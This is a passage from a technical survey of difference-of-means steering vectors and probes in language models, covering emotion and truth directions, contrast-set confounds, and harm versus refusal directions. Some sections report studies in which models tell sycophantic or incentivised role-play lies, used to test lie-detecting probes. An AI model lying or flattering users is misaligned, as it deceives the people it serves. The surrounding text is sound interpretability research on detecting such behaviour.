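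In a smaller model, even the report of an injected thought may come from a general shift towards answering "yes". Hahami and colleagues found that injections in Llama 3.1 8B raised the score of "yes" against "no" just as much for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, as for the question about an injected thought. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers, so this explanation does not directly apply to that model. Hahami and colleagues also found that Llama could identify which of ten sentences had received the injection, with up to 88% accuracy, which a general shift towards "yes" cannot explain.

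*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also steers with differences between two concepts, A − B and B − A. The baseline cancels out of these vectors if one subtracts before rescaling. The model reported a thought with both vectors for 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. So the model can detect an injection that doesn't depend on the baseline words, although the baseline did influence which concepts counted as often detected.

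A direct test would use several baselines for each concept, some with new words of the same kind and others with words of a different kind. New words of the same kind should change little. If words of a different kind changed how often the model reported a thought but not which concept it named, the baseline would mostly be affecting detection. If the model also stopped naming the concept, the published success rates would depend on both the concept and the baseline. If nothing changed, the next step would be to look for what the different vectors for one concept have in common.

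### Directions for emotions

Emotions are an intermediate case, because some have opposites and others, such as surprise, do not clearly have one. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from third-person stories, and found that these overlap with directions for the current speaker's emotion in a conversation. The model represents the other speaker's emotion separately. Related emotions have similar directions, and the main axes of variation are close to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Steering with the directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. *Functional Emotion Without Character* treats these results as evidence about emotion concepts, not about complete artificial emotions.

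For a list of emotions, an obvious baseline is the average over the list. Subtracting it removes whatever all the stories share, including the fact that someone is feeling something. But it also makes each vector depend on which other emotions are on the list. Suppose the list contains joy, with a valence of +1, and four unpleasant emotions, three with valences of −1 and boredom with −0.2. The average is −0.44. Subtracting it gives joy a valence of +1.44 and boredom +0.24, so adding the boredom vector would make the model's state more pleasant.

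Adding the same shift to every emotion vector doesn't change the main axes, because principal component analysis, the standard way to find them, first subtracts the mean of the vectors. The axes still depend on which emotions are on the list and whether the researcher rescaled the vectors beforehand. Cosines between emotion vectors do depend on the baseline, so anyone claiming that two emotions are "opposite" needs to state which baseline they used.

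Steering effects follow the same pattern, at least when the added vectors are small enough that the effect is proportional to the vector. Suppose that adding the vectors for three emotions changes the rate of some behaviour by +5, +2 and −1 percentage points. Using another baseline might lower all three effects by 3 points, to +2, −1 and −4. The difference between the first two emotions would still be 3 points, but the second would now appear to reduce the behaviour.

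## True against false statements: how the statements chosen change the direction

Researchers want a truth direction because it might show when a language model writes something that it internally represents as false. To find one, they compare true statements with false ones. Changing one word is often enough to make such a pair, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The direction they find depends on which statements they compare.

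### Simple facts and likely text

Marks and Tegmark used fixed templates to write true and false statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger or smaller. They also made negated versions of the city and Spanish-word statements by inserting "not". They ran the statements through three sizes of LLaMA-2 and mostly took the activation at the final full stop. Earlier, they had copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into the same prompt with a false one, and found that activations at the end of the statement influenced whether the model called it true.

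True statements also tend to be more likely as text. For example, "France" is more likely than "Japan" to follow "Paris is in". Truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the statement correlated at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. For the negated statements the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is also likely to follow "Paris is not in", where it makes the statement false. As a control, Marks and Tegmark computed directions from texts that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These directions classified the Spanish translations well. They did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tended to be false, so the truth directions must pick up more than likelihood.

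Some of those directions also transferred between very different topics. In the two larger models, classifiers that Marks and Tegmark trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. This was true for the difference of means and for two other methods.

In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, affirmative and negated statements about cities separated into true and false along the same line, but negation reversed which end was true. By layer 12 the lines for the two kinds of statement were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents both truth and a close association between words, such as "Paris" and "France", and that this association is correlated with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

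They also tested the directions by steering, adding each one to the activations for false translations and measuring how far the model moved towards labelling them true. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model was as confident as it was for true translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression on the same data. The difference of means from the likely and unlikely texts scored 0.70, although it classified truth poorly. A direction can therefore change whether the model labels a statement true even if the contrast set contained no true or false statements.

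### One direction that holds and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the effect of negation with a simple equation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the mean activation for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The four combinations are:

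| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives a different vector for each choice of statements:

- affirmative statements only: (t_G + t_P) − (−t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)
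- negated statements only: (t_G − t_P) − (−t_G + t_P) = 2(t_G − t_P)
- all four kinds in equal numbers: t_G − (−t_G) = 2t_G.

In the balanced set, t_P cancels within the true statements and within the false ones, and the μ terms cancel when one side's mean is subtracted from the other's. Up to a constant factor, t_G is the main effect of truth, and t_P is the interaction between truth and polarity. If a share q of the statements on each side is affirmative, the difference is 2t_G + 2(2q − 1)t_P. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the difference and t_G is 0.71 when all the statements are affirmative, 0.89 when 75% are, and 1 when half are.

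It might seem simpler to pair each true statement with its own negation, such as "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in France". Now every true statement is affirmative and every false one is negated. The difference is

(μ_aff − μ_neg) + (t_G + t_P) − (−t_G + t_P) = (μ_aff − μ_neg) + 2t_G.

The vector no longer includes the polarity-sensitive direction, but it now includes the general difference between affirmative and negated sentences, which has strong effects of its own. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) computed a difference of means from 150 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, and used it to steer six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families as they translated. With English source sentences, adding the vector negated the translation in 87% to 99% of cases, and subtracting it removed a negation in 77% to 95%, depending on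 the model. To keep this difference out of a truth direction, a researcher can add an equal number of pairs in which the negated statement is the true one, such as "Paris is not in Japan" and "Paris is in Japan". The two kinds of pair together make up the balanced set.

The equation also accounts for the way the lines turned in LLaMA-2-13B. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, the cosine between the affirmative-only and negated-only directions is

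(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

It is close to −1 when t_P is much longer than t_G, 0 when they are equally long, and close to 1 when t_G is much longer. If t_G grew relative to t_P from layer to layer, the lines would turn as Marks and Tegmark observed.

The name "polarity-sensitive truth direction" may be misleading. The product τ·p is +1 exactly when the sentence pairs a city with its own country, whether or not it contains "not". So t_P could be the direction of Marks and Tegmark's close association, unconnected to truth itself. The apparent interaction between truth and negation would then be a single variable, as with "mine" and "yours" in the Othello model.

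Number comparisons fit this interpretation. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along t_G but not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the model does not treat every statement as either affirmative or negated. An association variable would also produce this result, because two numbers are no more closely associated in a true comparison than in a false one.

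### How well two directions fit

Bürger and colleagues used least squares to estimate t_G and t_P from affirmative and negated statements on each of six topics, including chemical symbols and classes of animals. If every dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, their estimate of t_G is exactly half the difference of means over the balanced collection.

They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement projects higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for chance and 0 for perfect separation in reverse. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the AUROC along t_G was 0.98. Along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, even on topics left out of the fit.

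They also looked for further directions by averaging the true and the false statements separately within each dataset and removing the dataset's mean. Two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, and these components had cosines of 0.98 and 0.97 with t_G and t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not produce a third large component. Five other models had a similar pair of directions. But in the original activations, the two components explained only about 10% of the variance, so most of the variation between statements is unrelated to either.

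After Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the activations, they could still find a direction that separated true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. So each topic may add features that distinguish true from false statements only within that topic. The difference of means includes these features if the contrast set covers only one topic, and balancing the set across topics dilutes them. Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that truth has at least two dimensions.

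The balanced direction also worked on some lies that the model itself wrote. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B role-playing prompts, some of which gave it an incentive to lie, such as playing an estate agent trying to sell a house with termites. A difference-of-means classifier trained only on simple factual statements correctly labelled 90.5% of a set of 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Their own method, which also adjusts the threshold for polarity, reached 93.8%, and logistic regression reached 79%. The model mostly lied when it had an incentive and told the truth otherwise, so the classifiers might have detected the incentive rather than the lie. The difference-of-means classifier correctly labelled all six replies that were honest despite an incentive, but six are too few to rule out this explanation.

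### Pairs without truth labels

All these methods require someone to know which statements are true, which may be impossible for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without true/false labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They paired each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but the method doesn't use any information about which one.

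Subtracting the "No" mean from the "Yes" mean would mostly give the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". If each answer is correct half the time, the effect of truth cancels out in the subtraction. Burns and colleagues therefore remove the word difference by subtracting from each activation the mean of its own group. They then look for truth in how individual pairs differ from the average pair.

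Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear classifier that gives each version a probability of being true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. For each question, the classifier minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04. The second term is needed because a classifier that always gave 0.5 would make the first term zero. Training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the labelling with the higher accuracy, which uses the correct answers.

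Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. But when Burns and colleagues dropped the consistency condition and took the first principal component of the pair differences, they still got 70.1%. This suggests that most of CCS's accuracy came from the contrast pairs.

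### Finding something other than truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the consistency condition is not specific to truth. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, a classifier could output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss would then be [h − h]² = 0. The second would also be 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The loss would therefore be as low as it can be, even though the classifier's outputs don't depend on which answer is true. The proof doesn't show that a linear classifier on real activations could compute every such property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

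In one experiment, each prompt contained a film review and asked whether it was positive or negative. In one version, the prompt also stated the randomly assigned opinion of a character called Alice. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment.

The additive model shows how this can happen. Let y be +1 if "positive" is the correct answer and −1 if "negative" is, and let g be +1 or −1 according to Alice's opinion. After subtracting the group means, suppose that the difference between the two versions of a question is

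δ = 2y·t + 2g·u,

where t is the direction for a correct answer and u is the direction for an answer that agrees with Alice. If t and u are orthogonal, and u is twice as long, δ varies four times as much along u as along t. The first principal component is then u, so the method finds Alice's opinion.

A researcher who has truth labels can multiply each δ by its label y before averaging, and a random opinion then cancels out like any other balanced property. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the correct answer.

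Another experiment added the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, to the end of both versions of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many runs of CCS predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. Any fixed contribution from the word should largely cancel in the pair difference, so the result suggests that the word changed how the model represented the difference between "positive" and "negative". Matching the texts would not remove such an interaction.

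The effect was weaker when Alice's opinion was only implicit. In the examples, Alice misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but classified other texts correctly. Nearly half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct one.

Defenders of unsupervised methods could reply that future methods could use other properties of knowledge besides consistency under negation. Farquhar and colleagues answer that a representation of someone else's beliefs would have many of the same properties. A second reply, which they attribute to Burns, is that a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting text from the internet requires representing what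 many different groups believe, but neither side had counted them. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the feature they found may not represent Alice's belief, but only whether the two opinion words in the prompt match.

Later work kept the contrast pairs and looked for better ways to remove differences unrelated to knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this approach works only if knowledge is the most prominent difference left within the pairs once the difference in wording is removed.

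### Newer models and other kinds of falsehood

Whether negation flips the direction depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic classifiers at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well.

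At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. If the two are orthogonal, the cosine between the affirmative-only and negated-only directions there is about −0.6. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about 33%, which makes the cosine 0. In later layers, t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane with two equally important directions belongs to a transitional stage in the model's processing. Including negated statements therefore matters most in the early layers, because once t_P is small, affirmative statements alone give nearly the same direction as a balanced set.

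The directions for harder statements, about arithmetic or about how many cities in a list are in a given country, appeared later than those for simple facts and converged less clearly on a single direction. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could make them transfer better to tasks that require recalling facts.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B. Logistic classifiers trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics) worked well on the others, but failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lies, the model changed its original answer to match one the user had suggested. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend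 to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie.

A classifier trained on the second kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its predictions would raise the score to 0.72, so it had probably learned something about literal truth, but with the labels swapped. An instruction to be dishonest can therefore reverse the relation between a label and literal truth, much as "not" reverses the relation between truth and word association.

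A classifier trained on all the kinds of falsehood together worked well on all of them, so they had something in common despite the poor transfer between them. Ying and colleagues conclude that there are both general and specialised directions, and that a classifier trained on one kind of falsehood finds a combination of the two. The ordinary cosine between two classifiers only moderately predicted how well one would work on the other's data, with an R² of 0.56. Weighting the comparison by how much the test activations varied in each direction raised the R² to 0.98. A low cosine between two truth classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they track different things.

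Ying and colleagues also tried to count the general directions. They trained a classifier on all the data, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and so on. The first five directions each had high accuracy on every kind of truth. This doesn't mean that the model has five general truth variables, because removing a classifier's direction doesn't necessarily remove the difference between the means. A different test was more informative. They erased everything that a linear classifier could use to tell true from false in selected domains, then trained classifiers on another domain. These were still accurate on that domain and on some of the others, but not on all of them, which wouldn't happen if the model had a single truth variable.

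Post-training also changed how the directions relate. Classifiers trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. So a direction found with the same contrast set can detect sycophantic lies fairly well in one version of a model and poorly in another.

### What this implies for the three readings

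The simplest version of the feature reading fails because different sets of true and false statements give different vectors, which sometimes point in opposite directions. The reading can still hold for t_G, which a balanced set recovers and which dominates in later layers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason a network would learn such a variable. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true ones, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

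The evidence that large models use a general truth variable is mixed. Steering LLaMA-2 with Marks and Tegmark's difference of means from affirmative and negated statements changed how it classified unrelated translations. But when Ying and colleagues steered Llama, a general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while specialised directions strengthened it. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different kinds of direction and different tasks.

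The mixture reading works best for simple factual statements. It predicts how the vector changes with the share of negated statements, and the same two components appear across topics, in German, and in sentences with "and" or "or". It does not establish what the components represent, including whether t_P reflects truth or word association.

That recurrence counts against the strong relational reading, which implies that no fixed list of components should explain many contrasts. But sycophantic lies seem to require additions to the list, and the directions also change with the layer, the prompt and the model's training. A new kind of falsehood would therefore be a useful test of the mixture reading. If that reading is right, the difference of means for the new falsehood should be a weighted sum of directions already found at the same layer of the same model.

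## When the two sets differ in more than the concept

Negation changed the truth direction whenever the true and the false statements contained it in different proportions. Any other property can affect a difference of means in the same way, because subtraction keeps whatever differs in average strength between the two sets. Common examples are topic, length, writing style, the letter of an answer and the word the model is about to write.

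### Smiles that carried gender

The confound is visible in image models. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, used models that compress a photograph of a face into a vector and can draw a face from any such vector. He subtracted the mean vector of unsmiling faces from the mean vector of smiling faces to get a "smile vector", which could add or remove smiles. When he removed smiles with his first version, the faces also became more masculine.

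The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as "smiling" and "male". Smiling men made up 17% of the collection, unsmiling men 25%, smiling women 31% and unsmiling women 27%. That means 40% of the men smiled, compared with 53% of the women. (White gives these figures as 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the collection.) Men were 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones, and this difference of 13 percentage points was enough to show in the pictures. In the additive model, the smile vector therefore includes −0.13 times the step from a female face to a male one, so subtracting the vector moves a face 0.13 of that step towards male.

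White removed the effect by duplicating photographs until the two attributes were balanced. He did the same for smiling and having an open mouth, which go together much more often. Of the smiling faces, 75% had an open mouth, compared with 23% of the others. People do open their mouths when they smile, so this correlation is not an accident of sampling. It is a confound only if the researcher does not count an open mouth as part of a smile. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) also balanced smiling and gender in CelebA, although its attribute vectors came from linear classifiers rather than averages.

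A third confound, brightness, was harder to remove. White subtracted a vector for "blurry" to sharpen the model's pictures, but this also made them brighter. He concluded that the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he couldn't balance the two sets for it. Instead he applied a blur filter to a large set of photographs and made a new vector by subtracting the mean vector of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Subtracting this new vector sharpened the model's pictures without brightening them.

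Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer image generators by adding a vector to the encoded text prompt. They show that when the prompts for an age direction pair a young woman with an old man, moving a picture along the direction changes the person's gender as well as their age. To avoid this, they have a language model write balanced prompts, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and they average only over the tokens that express the concept. They illustrate the improvement with pictures but don't measure it separately. Choosing the tokens may not be enough without balanced prompts, because attention runs in both directions in some text encoders, so the activation at "old" can already reflect the word "man" after it.

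### Wording, length and answer letters

Text offers more ways for two sets to differ. One of the pairs for formality in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request to draft a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The requests also differ in medium and recipient. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list length, sentence structure, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as common differences between positive and negative prompts. Length can matter even if the words are well matched, because the last token of a longer text comes at a later position and has more text before it.

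With multiple-choice questions, the two sets can also differ in the letter of the answer, which is where Panickssery and colleagues took their activations. Suppose A is the answer showing the behaviour in 60% of two-choice questions. Then 60% of the positive inputs and 40% of the negative ones end in A, so the vector includes 0.2 times the difference between the activations for A and B. Swapping the order of the answers in some questions, until A and B are equally common in each set, removes this component.

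### A vector for one answer

The word the model is about to write is a more serious confound when researchers compare a model's successes with its failures. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a case in which the model gave one answer in nearly every success and the other in nearly every failure.

In one experiment, models had to judge whether a second statement follows from a first one ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", whereas "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" almost every time. It was right on 69.6% of 16,384 questions because "entailment" was the correct answer to about 70% of them, but it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

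To correct this, they subtracted the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes at layer 13 of 16, rescaled the difference to length 1, and added 1.5 times this vector to the activations while the model wrote its answer. When they applied the vector only to rules whose answer was "contradiction", accuracy on those rules rose to 100%. An intervention that made the model write "contradiction" every time would also score 100% on those rules, so this result does not show that the vector repaired the model's ability to reason.

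Their test, which they call Cross-Rule Transfer, separates these possibilities by using the vector where the model needs no help:

1. Find related rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate. For Llama, these were rules whose answer is "entailment".
2. Add the vector on every question about those rules, without first checking which answer is correct.
3. Measure how far accuracy falls, count how many of the new errors are the answer the vector was meant to promote, and test whether the change could be due to chance.
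4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, count the vector as a repair. If it falls and most errors are the promoted answer, count the vector as a bias towards that answer.

On 500 such questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. It now answered "contradiction" to 298 questions whose correct answer was "entailment". The result was stable over five samples of questions. A vector made from sentence pairs in MNLI, a more natural dataset, gave a similar result, with accuracy falling from at least 95% to 35.4%.

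Accuracy still fell to 44.2% when the first principal component of the activations replaced the difference of means. If successes and failures differ mainly in the answer given, both methods will find a direction that separates the answers.

The third step is less informative than it seems, because with only two possible answers, nearly every error on an entailment question must be "contradiction". But general damage to the model is unlikely, because its accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would give, and random vectors of the same length didn't change its answers.

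It is harder to tell whether the vector represents the word "contradiction" or the judgement that two statements conflict. Even if Llama had a real variable for conflict and the vector pointed exactly along it, adding the same amount on every question would raise this variable for compatible statements too, so the model would fail the test in the same way. Yuan and Vlachos therefore also varied when they added the vector. Adding it only at the token where the model writes its answer gave the full improvement on contradictions, while adding it only during the written reasoning before the answer gave none. This suggests that the vector represents the word, although a judgement that the model forms only when it writes its answer would have the same effect. A more direct check would be to compute the cosine between the vector and the difference between the output vectors (unembeddings) of the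 two answer words, which Yuan and Vlachos leave to future work.

They also compared the vector with a constant bonus added to the model's output score for one answer. On three other reasoning tasks, the two interventions gave exactly the same accuracy. For Llama this is weak evidence, because both made it answer "contradiction" every time, which guarantees equal accuracy.

The clean result comes from this one model with a billion parameters. Qwen 3.5 9B was initially only 45.2% accurate on the entailment rules, so it didn't meet the condition in the first step. Its vector pushed towards "entailment" and raised accuracy to 74.2%. This fits a bias towards one answer, but it isn't a valid run of the test. Gemma 4 E4B was accurate enough to qualify, but Yuan and Vlachos give no transfer result for it.

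Their account of the Llama experiment is also inconsistent. In one place, they say that the successes and failures all came from contradiction questions, and that the successes came from prompts with worked examples. The answer word would then differ between the two sets, as their explanation requires, but the worked examples may differ too. Elsewhere, they say that the successes were almost all entailment questions and the failures almost all contradictions. Llama would then have answered "entailment" in both sets, and the vector would reflect the type of question instead of the answer.

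The other inconsistency concerns the strength of the vector. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrected the contradictions without damaging the entailments. Yet their results show 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a drop to 68% only at 1.5. The 69.6% accuracy they list without steering is for the full set of questions. If the other figures also cover the full set, strengths from 0.25 to 1 corrected the contradictions without damaging the entailments.

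### The truth or the model's own answers

To find a direction for validity, for example, a researcher must choose whether the positive examples are arguments that are valid or arguments that the model calls valid. The two choices introduce different confounds.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, chose the model's answers, because they wanted to study what the model itself takes to be valid. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not it is true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist, but its conclusion is implausible. People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions, and so do language models. Qwen 2.5 32B,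 answering without written reasoning, called these shares of the arguments valid:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 32.5% | 2% |

Suppose there are equally many arguments of each kind. If the researcher sorts them by actual validity, half the conclusions in each set are plausible, so plausibility cancels in the difference of means. If she sorts them by the model's answers, 68% of the "valid" set have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of the "invalid" set. The validity vector then includes 0.35 times the plausibility direction, even if the network represents validity and plausibility separately. Keeping only the arguments that the model classified correctly reduces the imbalance, but 62% of the valid set and 41% of the invalid set still have plausible conclusions.

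Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the two vectors were similar. In Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 14B, the average cosine between the validity vector and a plausibility vector from single statements was between 0.48 and 0.64. Control vectors for harmlessness and for whether one term is broader than another had cosines with the validity vector between −0.17 and 0.13.

The sorting explains only part of this. If the directions for the model's verdict and for plausibility were orthogonal and equally long, a gap of 35 percentage points would produce a cosine of 0.33. Asking Qwen 2.5 32B to reason step by step before answering reduces the gap to about 10 points, which would produce a cosine of about 0.1. But across the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the cosine.

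So the two vectors have something else in common, which may be a real link between validity and truth in the network, or may be approval. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations just before the answer, and "valid" and "true" both mean that something is right. The control tasks don't rule out approval, since "harmless" and "broader term" don't mean that.

The choice of labels matters more for another of their findings. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the validity and plausibility vectors were more similar where plausibility influenced the model's judgements more. This could reflect how the network represents the two concepts. But the more plausibility influences a model's answers, the more unevenly plausible conclusions are split between the sets it labels "valid" and "invalid", and this imbalance alone raises the cosine similarity between the vectors. Repeating the analysis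 with sets sorted by actual validity would show how much of the relationship remains.

Sorting by the truth can also fail, because the model may not detect the difference. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer to contradictions and entailments, so a difference of means between the two kinds of question might contain only the wording of the rules. Sorting by the model's answers guarantees that the sets differ in something that affects the output, but the sets then also differ in the output itself.

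### Harmful requests and refusals

The same problem arises with refusal in chat models. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a "refusal direction" in the standard way, by taking the mean activation at the last token of 450 harmful requests and subtracting the mean for 450 harmless ones. Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets differ in both harm and refusal. If h is the direction for harm and r the direction for refusal, the contrast gives h + r. The two sets also come from different datasets, so they may differ in style and topic.

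To separate h from r, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, perhaps because they contain an alarming word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such requests for three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the fixed text that the chat format inserts between the request and the reply.

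At each position, they computed the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. Then they checked which mean the mismatched requests were closer to. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harm, so harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the mean for refused harmful requests. Just before the reply, the activations grouped by refusal instead, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

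In Llama 2, the difference-of-means direction for harm at the first position had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the one for refusal at the second. This alone doesn't show that they are different variables, since a network could store one variable along different directions at different positions. So Zhao and colleagues also designed a test in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers. They gave the model a harmless request, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding a direction that represents harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents the tendency to refuse should leave it at "No". In Qwen 2, the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly" and the refusal direction generally left it at "No", and the results for the other models were similar. A similar test could also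 help with the contradiction vector, by asking a question to which "No" means that two statements conflict.

Later studies support the separation, though the degree varies by model and layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine between the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B varies by layer, and they differ most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in activation that accompanies a refusal, and finds a cosine of at most 0.10 in any layer.

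*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. However, refusal seemed to depend specifically on harm in only two of the four models. In a third it seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgements. An initial effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a comparison with random vectors of the same length, so the study's causal evidence comes only from Qwen.

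### Matching and balancing

The most direct remedy is to write pairs that differ as little as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 subjects per concept and changes only the end of the sentence, as in "an engineer is young" and "an engineer is old". *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) puts both versions of each prompt into one shared template. It also tests the vectors on candidate test prompts, and keeps a set of prompts only if steering a behaviour has at least 1.5 times as large an effect on that behaviour as the largest effect of steering one behaviour on another. This check can reveal a confound only if the confound is one of the behaviours measured.

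Inputs that differ in only one word can also differ in that word's associations, frequency or length. "Old" and "young" have different associations and are not equally common. In the same collection of templates, the opposite of "nearby" is "far away", which is a word longer. For some concepts, no minimal change exists. Turning a harmful request into a harmless one, for example, usually changes its topic. A computer can apply White's blur filter exactly, so the blurred and original images match closely in other respects. However, the resulting vector represents the kind of blur that the filter produces, and photographs can also be blurred by camera movement.

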